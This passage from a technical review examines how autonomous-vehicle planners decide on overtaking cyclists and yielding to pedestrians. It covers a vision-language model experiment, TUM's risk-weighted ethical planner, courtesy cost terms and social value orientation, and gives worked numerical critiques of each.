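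Suryana and colleagues say their method isn't an endorsement of breaking traffic rules and can't determine the right weights. They also acknowledge that the formulas may not match what people care about. Both studies used a single simulated cyclist, and nobody asked real cyclists or drivers whether the scores reflected their experience. The supervision paper adds that a simple threshold isn't enough to judge whether a pass is safe with oncoming traffic or on a hilly road.

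### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a list of human reasons changes such models' choices. The models received a picture of the road from the driver's position, along with the speeds and distances, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. The list contained the 13 types of reason from the expert interviews, with avoiding physical harm always first.

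The team ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 thirty times each in every condition. None of them overtook without the list. With the list, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also instructed either to reason step by step or to compare the two options in turn. The smallest model never overtook with the list alone, but it did in 8 and 11 runs with the two reasoning instructions.

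Suryana and colleagues treat overtaking as the correct answer, saying that a clear majority of experts recommended it. But the interview paper attributes that recommendation to only six of 18 experts. The team chose the instructions for its main experiment partly because they reliably made the model overtake, so the high overtaking rate doesn't show that the model had weighed the reasons well.

The main experiment added an oncoming vehicle and tested 120 combinations of conditions. A regression estimated the separate effect of each change from the baseline. The baseline had an oncoming vehicle 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody behind, a passenger in no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on answer length.

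| Change from the baseline | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Answer limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The observed rates at 1.7 seconds were close to zero, so the regression overstates the baseline risk. The model responded sensibly to the distance of the oncoming vehicle but in effect gave little or no weight to time. It was less likely to overtake when a passenger was in a hurry, and the time already spent following had no significant effect.

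The length of the model's answer affected its decision more than anything on the road did. With an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93% of runs when its answers had no length limit and in none when they had to be brief. The long answers took almost 20 seconds on average, so the oncoming vehicle would have passed before the car reached a decision. Even the brief answers took more than five seconds, so a real car would need a faster planner to make the final decision.

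The team then had the model direct a car in a driving simulator by giving brief answers. The car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming. They left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and access, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

The Delft papers also give different figures for how long a cyclist tolerates being followed. The supervision program uses five seconds. *CARE-Drive* uses ten seconds in one place and cites discomfort after about 20 in another. All three figures come at least partly from the same field test, by Oskina and colleagues, so engineers shouldn't treat any of them as an established limit.

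### Aborting a pass

A planner also has to decide what to do if an oncoming car appears after it has started to pass. In the worked example, the car needs 12.4 m to slow from 50 km/h to the cyclist's speed. Until it is that close to the cyclist, it can brake and move back behind the cyclist, provided no other car has filled the space.

At 12.4 m, the planner must either complete the pass or abort it. Completing it from there takes another 3.2 seconds if the car again moves back into its lane once it is 10 m ahead. With an oncoming car at 50 km/h, this requires 90 m of clear road, plus a safety margin. If the planner can't confirm that this much road is clear, it should abort while it still can.

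Once the fronts of the car and the bicycle are level, braking no longer brings the car back behind the cyclist. A car 4.5 m long takes 2.3 seconds to slow to the cyclist's speed, and by then its rear is 7.9 m ahead of the bicycle. At a steady 50 km/h, it would have gained the same lead in 1.4 seconds. Braking would still make a head-on crash less severe, but it keeps the car in the opposite lane for longer. A slower pass takes longer but is easier to abort. If the car is going only 3 m/s faster than the cyclist, it can match the cyclist's speed after gaining 2.4 m on the bicycle.

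Rasch and colleagues found that drivers passing a cyclist on the rural road began steering back into their lane sooner when an oncoming vehicle was present, and sooner still when it was close. On the test track, drivers also steered back sooner when an oncoming vehicle was present, but its distance had no clear effect. Some drivers began to steer back before they had fully passed the cyclist, which shifts risk onto the cyclist just as a narrower gap does. Differences between individual drivers accounted for 45% of the variation in timing on the test track, so there is no single human habit for a planner to copy.

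A planner can make the same mistake if it penalises every moment spent over the centre line, because returning early then reduces the penalty but leaves the cyclist less room. The clearance limit should therefore stay in force until the rear of the car is well past the bicycle. The planner also needs to keep checking whether it can still abort the pass. The two-buffer method in Baidu's patent helps keep small measurement errors from reversing a decision to pass, but the planner has to override it when a car is oncoming.

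## Weighting risk by who would be hurt

When a car crosses the centre line to pass a cyclist, a penalty based on clearance makes it hard to weigh the cyclist's safety against that of the people in the car and in oncoming traffic, because a metre of space beside a bicycle doesn't give people the same protection as a metre beside an oncoming truck. Some planners therefore use risk instead of distance. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. These planners calculate it for each person nearby and combine the results.

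*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner of this kind, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2023. TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) gives the example of a car about to overtake a bicycle while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. The planner estimates the risk to everyone involved and, if the situation is unclear, waits until the risk to all of them is acceptable.

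### Estimating the probability of a collision

For each road user, a neural network predicts the most likely path and how far the person might stray from it. At every time step, the prediction takes the form of a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in two dimensions. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, explains how the planner turns this into a collision probability. It adds up all the probability within the area that the car would occupy:

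$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here f is the probability density of the other road user's position, and the limits are the edges of the car. The planner accounts for the length of a vehicle or bicycle by combining three distributions, one each for the front, middle and rear. The calculation covers only errors in predicting other people's movements, not errors in the sensors or in the car's own steering.

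The result depends heavily on the assumed prediction error, because a normal distribution falls off steeply. The table shows the chance that a cyclist strays far enough sideways to touch the car, for two values of the standard deviation of the cyclist's position.

| Gap | Standard deviation 0.3 m | Standard deviation 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.62% | 3.0% |
| 1.0 m | 0.043% | 0.62% |
| 1.5 m | 0.00003% | 0.009% |

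Adding 10 cm to the assumed error makes the calculated probability of a collision at 1.5 m about 300 times as high. Even the smaller error implies one collision in every 160 passes at 0.75 m, far more than happen on real roads. At 1.5 m it implies about one in 3.5 million, which is too rare to check against a few thousand recorded overtakes.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same network in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, especially about the first moments of each prediction. They switched to a simpler model whenever the predicted acceleration was too high. They also set a minimum for the prediction error, because a very small error could lead their program to calculate a risk of zero during an actual collision.

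### Estimating the harm

The harm model starts with how abruptly a collision would change each road user's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_r}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad v_r = \sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and v_r is the speed of one road user relative to the other. In the reference case, the car and the cyclist are going the same way, so v_r is the difference in their speeds, 8.9 m/s. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, a collision changes the car's speed by about 0.5 m/s and the cyclist's by 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h.

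A heavier vehicle makes little difference to the cyclist. A 7,500 kg truck would change the cyclist's speed by 8.8 m/s. Slowing down helps much more, because at 30 km/h the car would change the cyclist's speed by only 3.1 m/s. For the car's passengers, the serious danger is in the opposite lane. In a head-on collision with a 15-tonne truck, at 50 km/h each, the car's speed would change by 25 m/s and the truck's by 2.5 m/s.

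The model then converts the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

H is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury. The coefficients come from US crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm from the same change in speed. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than those on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so Geisslinger and colleagues treated both sides alike.

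They deliberately left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. They also avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

The formula for the change in speed assumes that the two road users move together after they collide. This is reasonable when a car runs into the back of a bicycle, but less so when a car hits a cyclist during a close pass. The car may only brush the handlebar, and the cyclist may then ride on unhurt or fall under a wheel.

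To get one risk value for each person, the planner takes the highest product of probability and harm at any moment along the trajectory:

$$R = \max_t\, p(t)\,H(t)$$

The planner uses the highest risk at any moment instead of adding up the risks from successive moments, because they aren't independent. This also means that a slow pass isn't penalised for taking longer, as it is when a planner adds up clearance penalties over time. The drawback is that driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds counts the same as doing so for one.

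### A limit on acceptable risk

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and considers only those in the highest level available. A trajectory can reach the top level only if its risk stays below a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If the planner can't find a valid trajectory, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car must stay behind two cyclists because overtaking them would exceed R_max.

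For example, suppose a collision at 50 km/h has a harm value of 0.08 for the cyclist, the standard deviation of the cyclist's position is 0.3 m, and R_max is 0.0001. On the narrow road where the car can leave only 0.5 m without crossing the line, the collision probability is 4.8% and the risk is 0.0038, or 38 times the limit. The planner therefore has to follow the cyclist, or cross the line if the risk from oncoming traffic is low enough.

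With these numbers, the limit has the same effect as a minimum margin of 0.91 m. The margin grows to 1.21 m if the standard deviation is 0.4 m. It shrinks to 0.77 m if the car slows to 30 km/h and the harm drops to 0.02. This flexibility is useful, but a pass at 0.77 m would be illegal in British Columbia.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for R_max. They suggest today's human drivers as a first benchmark but expect the public to demand much safer driving from automated vehicles.

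### Combining everyone's risk

Among valid trajectories, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total of risk, comfort and mobility costs. The risk cost has four parts:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R$$

- J_B is the average risk over all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle; it favours the lowest total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, and favours equality.
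- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence. It gives priority to the worst-off.
- J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by a factor r between 0 and 1, which measures how far that person is responsible for the danger.

The last term in the preprint has J_B, which would cancel out the first term, but the text makes clear that J_R is meant.

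The total needs several parts because each can make a bad choice when used alone. Geisslinger gives three examples with two people and two options:

| Option A | Option B | Principles that choose A | Principles that choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
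| Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

In the second example, a planner that considered only equality would choose certain, maximum harm to both people over a small chance of minor harm to one. Adding the other principles prevents this, but the equality term can still reward the planner for increasing someone's risk. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.0010 and the passengers' risk is zero. With a weight of 1 on both terms, the average risk and the inequality add up to 0.0015. If the planner raises the passengers' risk to 0.0004 without helping the cyclist, the total falls to 0.0013.

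This can happen with any number of road users. Raising the lowest of n risks by a small amount δ increases the total-risk cost by w_Bδ/n and reduces the equality cost by 2w_Eδ/n. Adding pointless risk therefore lowers the planner's overall cost whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, unless another term offsets the reduction. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their own test, which meet this condition.

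To find weights that people would accept, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine choices similar to those in the table. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, equality counts too little to favor adding to one person's risk without reducing anyone else's. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. But 80% of the participants were men, and most were German, so they don't represent the public.

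Averaging risk over everyone nearby also makes the cyclist's risk count for less when more people are around. If the only people nearby are the cyclist and the car's passengers, the cyclist's risk counts for half of J_B. With another 18 road users who are in no danger, it counts for a twentieth. The equality term shrinks in the same proportion while the penalty for delay stays the same, so the car would be more likely to pass a cyclist closely on a busy street than on an empty one. A limit on each person's risk would avoid this problem.

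The term for the worst-off doesn't make the car give the cyclist more room either. It leaves out probability, so at a given speed it is the same for a pass at 0.75 m as for one at 1.5 m, though it does reward slowing down.

### Discounting a careless pedestrian

A person can be responsible for a collision because they broke a traffic rule, were driving a heavy vehicle or could have avoided the collision, like the rear driver in a rear-end crash. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each person can legally reach. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's legal area, the cyclist is responsible and the planner gives their risk less weight.

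Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and discourages people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. It also changes whom the car protects. Suppose a pedestrian crosses on red and faces a risk of 0.010 if the car goes straight. Swerving would remove that risk but expose the passengers to a risk of 0.003. Based on total risk alone, the car would swerve. But if the pedestrian has an r of 0.8, their risk counts as only 0.002, so the car goes straight.

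As printed in the preprint, the formula can even reward the planner for endangering a pedestrian, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the responsibility term. With four road users and an r of 0.5, the pedestrian's risk adds a quarter of its value to the cost and subtracts half. In a dissertation, Geisslinger warns that such a design could amount to punishing people and corrects the formula by dividing both terms by the same number. The responsibility discount can then reduce the weight of a person's risk but can't turn that risk into a benefit.

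Even the corrected version requires the car to judge responsibility in a fraction of a second. A cyclist who swerves out of a marked lane to avoid a pothole might look responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone who runs into the road to escape an attacker. They leave the values of r for future research, so a designer could set r to zero for pedestrians and cyclists. This would give up the deterrent effect, but that effect is speculative, and a child who runs after a ball isn't trying to exploit the car's caution.

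### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally, a selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. They tested the planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios came from real traffic, while others were deliberately dangerous. The scenarios were also difficult. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad, the winning programs in the two phases solved only 36% and 50% of the problems.

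The other road users followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car, so one of them could slowly drive into the back of it. Responsibility means little under these conditions, and the researchers left that term out. The test therefore provides no evidence about the responsibility term, which is the most controversial part of the formula.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. The ethical planner exposed other road users, especially vulnerable ones, to much less risk than the selfish planner, while the risk to the car was similar. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one.

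The simulated accidents gave a less clear result. Total harm to other road users as a group was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The accidents are still a more important check than the risk scores. The ethical planner was minimising risk as estimated by the same model that produced the scores, so it was likely to score well even if the model was wrong.

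According to TUM, the team had tested the planner only in simulation as of February 2023. TUM planned to try it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same definition of risk in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. Their system learns to drive efficiently while keeping its accumulated risk below a limit, and replays dangerous situations more often during training because they are rare. They report that it produced less risk than the methods they compared it with, in recorded traffic that included cyclists and pedestrians. However, the system predicted the movements of cyclists and pedestrians by adding random errors to the paths they actually took, which a car on the road can't know in advance.

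To save computing time, the software first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user will overlap on their expected paths, and calculates a detailed collision probability only if they do. This shortcut could also matter for close passes, because if the outlines fit tightly, a pass at 0.1 m has no overlap and therefore no risk cost.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

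Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should also consider how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. Their example is a car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car's software may correctly predict that the manoeuvre is safe, while the people in the slower vehicle are surprised and feel unsafe.

Their planner can minimise three kinds of risk. The egoistic version uses the car's own estimate of collision risk. The altruistic version uses the risk as it would look to other road users, who are uncertain about the car's path. The collective version averages the two. Nobody yet has a good model of what other road users expect, so the researchers set the level of their uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

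The simulations covered 683 scenarios, also from CommonRoad: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the uncertainty level, and increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one left turn, the car went ahead of an approaching vehicle when using the egoistic planner, but stopped to let it pass when using the collective one.

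The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk. Compared with the collective planner, it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making other people much safer. At the T-junctions, it even came closer to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic planner did, with an average of 3.6 to 4.0 m between their centres, compared with 4.1 m. Giving no weight to the car's own passengers is therefore a poor way to protect others, since a collision involves both sides.

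The collective planner wasn't always more cautious. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them when uncertainty was moderate or high. In the reference case, this approach would make the car more careful when it comes up behind a cyclist who can't see it. But the paper reports no results for cyclists or pedestrians, the other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the score again came from the planners' own risk formula.

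Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the TUM planner for considering risk only from the car's perspective. They are right about uncertainty but wrong that the planner doesn't account for differences in severity, since its harm model gives the car a speed change of 0.5 m/s and the cyclist one of 8.4 m/s.

### The dispute over the principles

Later in 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo made a different criticism in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the TUM planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

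The priority for the worst-off may well have been taken out of context. The philosopher John Rawls proposed it for designing the basic institutions of a society. He was concerned with people's prospects over their whole lives, which are very different from the harm someone might suffer in a single overtake. The idea may still be useful in a planner, but it needs a separate justification.

The conflict between principles is less damaging. In the dissertation he submitted in October 2023, Geisslinger treats this conflict as the reason for combining the principles, and his three examples show why no single one is enough. But combining them doesn't resolve the conflict. When one trajectory has lower total risk and another distributes risk more equally, the choice depends on how the principles are weighted, and the ethical theories don't specify those weights.

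### What risk leaves out

The harm model includes injury but not fear, so a pass at 1.5 m scores little better than one at 1.0 m, although the wider pass feels much safer to the cyclist. If the passing distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and a collision has a harm of 0.08, the risk is 0.00003 at 1.0 m and practically zero at 1.5 m.

Raising the weight on risk is an impractical way to get the wider gap. If the planner balances the cyclist's risk against a squared penalty for leaving the middle of the lane, producing a gap of 1.5 m takes about 3,000 times the weight that produces 1.0 m. A weight that high would make the planner react strongly to tiny changes in the estimated probabilities, which are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. A better design would use risk to decide whether to pass and how fast, and keep a separate clearance term to set the gap.

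## Adding courtesy to the objective

A car can overtake a cyclist at 1.5 m, then turn into a side road just ahead and force the cyclist to brake. If the cyclist has enough time to react, the risk of a collision is low and the gap never becomes small, so the risk and clearance terms penalize this plan only slightly. Engineers can discourage such plans by adding a courtesy term, which penalizes a plan for the inconvenience it causes another road user.

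### The formula and its three alternatives

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add inconvenience to the car's ordinary cost function:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{alt}})$$

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_other is the other person's cost if the car follows its plan and they respond in the way that suits them best. C_alt is their cost in an alternative case, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The car gets no credit for making someone better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, according to which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

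They consider three alternatives:

- The vehicle is absent, and the person has the road to themselves.
- The vehicle is fully helpful and does whatever is best for the person, such as braking to let them in.
- The vehicle carries on as before, for example by holding its speed, and the person makes the best of it.

The alternative that the car's behaviour is compared with can change who goes first. In one simulation, a driver wanted to turn right as the self-driving car approached from the left, going straight on. The driver could have turned immediately if the car were absent or fully helpful. Compared with either of those alternatives, making the driver wait added a penalty, so the car slowed down to let the driver go first. The car went first when the alternative was carrying on as before, because the driver would have had to wait anyway and there was no added penalty.

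Sun and colleagues subtract C_alt so that the car isn't penalised for costs it didn't cause. When C_alt is based on a fully helpful vehicle, however, the subtraction doesn't affect the car's choice. Because no plan can make the person better off than the most helpful one, the planner subtracts the same number from the cost of every plan. The same is true when C_alt is based on an absent vehicle, unless the car could make the person better off than if it weren't there. Only the third alternative regularly leads to different decisions from simply adding the other person's cost to the objective.

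### Tests with drivers

The simulations scaled cars, roads and speeds down to one tenth, with a speed limit of 1 m/s and a planner that looked one second ahead. In a lane change with both vehicles starting at 0.85 m/s, a car without the courtesy term cut in closely and forced the driver behind it to brake. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to slow down. When both vehicles started at 0.9 m/s, the courteous car merged behind the driver. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver before turning left.

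The "driver" in these simulations was a program, and the planner knew that program's cost function exactly. The results therefore show that the formula works as intended under ideal conditions, but not that real people would find the car courteous.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with human driving using recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They learned the weights of two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, from 100 of the lane changes and tested both on the other 53. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to those of the human drivers and left more room for the driver behind.

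Sun and colleagues conclude that human drivers are probably trying to be courteous. But drivers may also leave a larger gap to avoid being hit from behind, and the simple safety term in both cost functions may not fully capture that motive. In both the recordings and the simulations, the other road user was always a driver, never a cyclist or pedestrian.

### A cyclist who has to brake

Suppose the cyclist in the reference case is riding at 5 m/s when the car turns across the cycle lane just ahead. The cyclist brakes to 2 m/s at 1.5 m/s², then accelerates back to 5 m/s at 0.5 m/s². This takes eight seconds and delays the cyclist by 2.4 seconds. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, regaining the lost speed takes about 945 joules, or more than nine seconds of pedalling at 100 watts.

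If the cyclist's penalty is one point for each second lost plus one point for every 250 joules of extra effort, the turn gives the cyclist a penalty of 6.2 points. If the car could instead stay behind and turn after the cyclist has passed the side road, losing five seconds for a penalty of 5 points, it would wait when λ is 1.

This result depends on knowing what cyclists care about. An engineer who reused a driver's cost function might count only the lost time, because a driver regains speed by pressing the accelerator. The cyclist's cost would then be only 2.4 points, and the car would turn ahead of them unless λ was above 2.1. The planner also has to look far enough ahead, since a one-second horizon would miss most of the cyclist's delay and effort.

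Neither figure includes fear, which engineers would have to estimate from cyclists' own ratings. In *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, 29 cyclists rated the risk they felt while a vehicle followed or overtook them, but the experiment didn't include a car turning across their path.

Now suppose the car has begun to steer towards the side road but can still stop before entering the cycle lane. If it stops, the cyclist slows to 4 m/s as a precaution and loses 1.9 points. The table shows each plan's courtesy penalty before multiplication by λ.

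| Alternative | Turning ahead, before the car starts to steer | Finishing the turn, once started | Stopping, once started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle absent | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Vehicle fully helpful | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Vehicle carrying on as before | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

Before the turn, all three alternatives give the same penalty, because the cyclist could have ridden straight on in each case. Once the car is turning, "carrying on as before" means finishing the turn, so the penalty disappears and the courtesy term no longer favours stopping. Engineers who use this alternative should fix it at what the car was doing before the manoeuvre began, instead of updating it in every planning cycle.

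The third alternative is also a poor choice for passing distance. A car that carried on in the middle of the reference lane would pass the cyclist at 0.75 m. That pass therefore has no courtesy penalty, and moving over to 1.5 m brings no reduction. With either of the other alternatives, a wider pass reduces the penalty, provided the cyclist's cost function includes discomfort from close passes.

### Mixing rewards by an angle

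Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much a person cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ that combines two rewards:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0°, only the person's own reward counts. At 45°, both people's rewards count equally, and at 90°, only the other person's counts. At −45°, the person benefits from the other's losses.

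Between 0° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos φ leaves the car's own reward plus tan φ times the other person's, so tan φ has the same role as λ in the courtesy term. With the costs in the cyclist example, the car waits if the angle is above 39°. If the planner counts only the cyclist's lost time, the angle has to be above 64°. Like λ, the angle is useful only if the planner has a realistic estimate of the other person's costs. Angles near 90° also give the car's passengers almost no weight, which worked badly in the altruistic risk planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested.

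Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle to predict human drivers. They analysed 92 merges on a US highway and compared their predictions with those of a baseline that treated other vehicles as moving obstacles. Modelling drivers as selfish but responsive to each other reduced the error by 5%, while estimating each driver's angle as the merge unfolded reduced it by 25%.

A driver's estimated angle often reflects their behavior at that moment more than a lasting trait. In one merge, the driver in the main lane appeared selfish after two seconds, more cooperative after five, when they dropped back to make room, and selfish again once the other car had merged. *SocialTraj* (2025), a newer prediction method, assumes that the angle stays constant during a short interaction, so it would miss such a change.

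Estimating a cyclist's angle may be harder still. Schwarting and colleagues found that an estimate is reliable only while two road users strongly affect each other. A cyclist riding straight ahead may not react to a car behind them, so the planner would have to decide how to pass before it had a reliable estimate.

### Versions for pedestrians and cyclists

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to a car meeting one pedestrian on a straight road. They trained separate versions of the car by trial and error in simulation, at angles of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. The car's own reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision. The pedestrian's reward rose with their walking speed towards the other side, but only if they crossed in front of the car, and it shrank as the car came close.

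At 0°, the car sometimes accelerated to stop the pedestrian from crossing first. At 80°, it slowed down early to let them cross. The average minimum distance from the pedestrian increased with the angle. None of the versions hit anyone in two sets of 1,000 test runs, including one in which the pedestrian crossed without paying attention to the car.

The collision penalty is part of the car's own reward, so its weight falls from 100 at 0° to 17 at 80°. A larger angle is meant to give the pedestrian's interests more weight, but it also reduces the penalty for hitting them. It would be safer to keep the collision penalty outside the formula and use the angle only to balance delay and comfort.

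The car's behaviour also depended on the simulated pedestrian it trained with. At first, even versions with angles close to 90° learned to drive aggressively, because the pedestrian was cautious and the car rarely discovered the benefit of yielding. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. They guessed the pedestrian's preferences and left tests with real people for later.

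Other work on social value orientation has also focused on cars. In *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), 14 people drove towards a left-turning automated vehicle in a simulator. *Learn2Drive* (2025) uses social value orientation to control a car with a human driver behind it, and *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses it to model drivers' choices at a traffic bottleneck.

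A test with cyclists is now more practical. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a system that lets a real automated vehicle and a person on a stationary bicycle meet in a shared virtual environment. In selected manoeuvres, the vehicle followed much the same path as on a proving ground. Researchers could use such a system to compare a cyclist's braking and ratings at different values of λ when a car turns across the cyclist's path, without endangering anyone.

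### Yielding that confuses people

The courtesy formula assumes that the other person knows what the car is about to do, but a real cyclist has to guess. If the car slows down beside the cyclist to let them go first, the cyclist may brake too, thinking the car is about to turn. In the example, a cyclist who slows to 4 m/s while working out what the car will do loses 1.9 points, even though the car slowed to avoid inconveniencing them. The car would be easier to understand if it dropped clearly behind the cyclist well before the side road.

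The virtual-reality study *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) found that unusual speeds can confuse pedestrians. A vehicle that approached slowly and then accelerated surprised twice as many participants as the other two vehicles in the same 15 km/h group, and several participants said its low initial speed confused them.

Unexpected yielding can also endanger people behind the car. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 *Wired* analysis of self-driving car crashes in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of them. They attribute many of these crashes to the self-driving car behaving unexpectedly. The percentage alone doesn't show this, since drivers also run into cars that have stopped for ordinary reasons. Still, a planner should account for the traffic behind before it brakes out of courtesy.

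### Pedestrians who take advantage

If pedestrians learn that a car always yields, they can step in front of it whenever they like, so the car might hardly move on a busy street. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

Some evidence suggests that people would behave this way. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey of 589 people in China in which those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. However, the participants were responding to videos, and trusting a car to stop is different from deliberately exploiting it. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* argues that exploitation also has a social downside, because it breaks rules that other people expect everyone to follow.

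In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution with a real vehicle. Their planner treats each meeting as a series of rounds in which the car and the pedestrian each choose to go fast or slow. The car becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that it won't, so pedestrians can't rely on it to give way.

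In the experiment, 27 people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. That percentage is a poor guide to who would win on a real street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, to create as many conflicts as possible.

The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision or near miss was only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were mostly avoiding an uncomfortable invasion of their personal space. The participants also had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and an operator on board could stop it at any time. Three people deliberately tested whether the operator would stop it. The experiment doesn't show whether the occasional refusal to yield reduced exploitation, because it included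 no vehicle that always yielded for comparison.

Even if it did, the method would be hard to justify at normal traffic speeds, because it deters people by exposing them to a small risk of injury or a larger risk of being frightened. When the model accounts for one player being stronger, it also makes the car less likely to yield to a pedestrian, who has more to lose in a collision. A better response is to limit courtesy without threatening anyone. The car could yield whenever safety or the law requires it, and otherwise keep a steady, predictable speed while remaining ready to stop. Some people would still take advantage, but the result would be delay rather than injury.

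### Courtesy to one person that delays others

Sun and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car that had to enter the opposite lane to get around an obstruction. A human driver was approaching in that lane, and another car was waiting behind the self-driving one. With a high λ and the fully helpful alternative, the self-driving car backed up to block the car behind until the human driver had passed. The planner counted only inconvenience to the approaching driver, not the delay to the car behind. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads and that it is difficult to be courteous to everyone.

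An obvious remedy is to add up the inconvenience to everyone. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) does this for cars choosing a route. For each automated car, it simulates the traffic with and without that car and adds up the differences in everyone else's travel time. This applies the "vehicle absent" alternative to all the other drivers at once.

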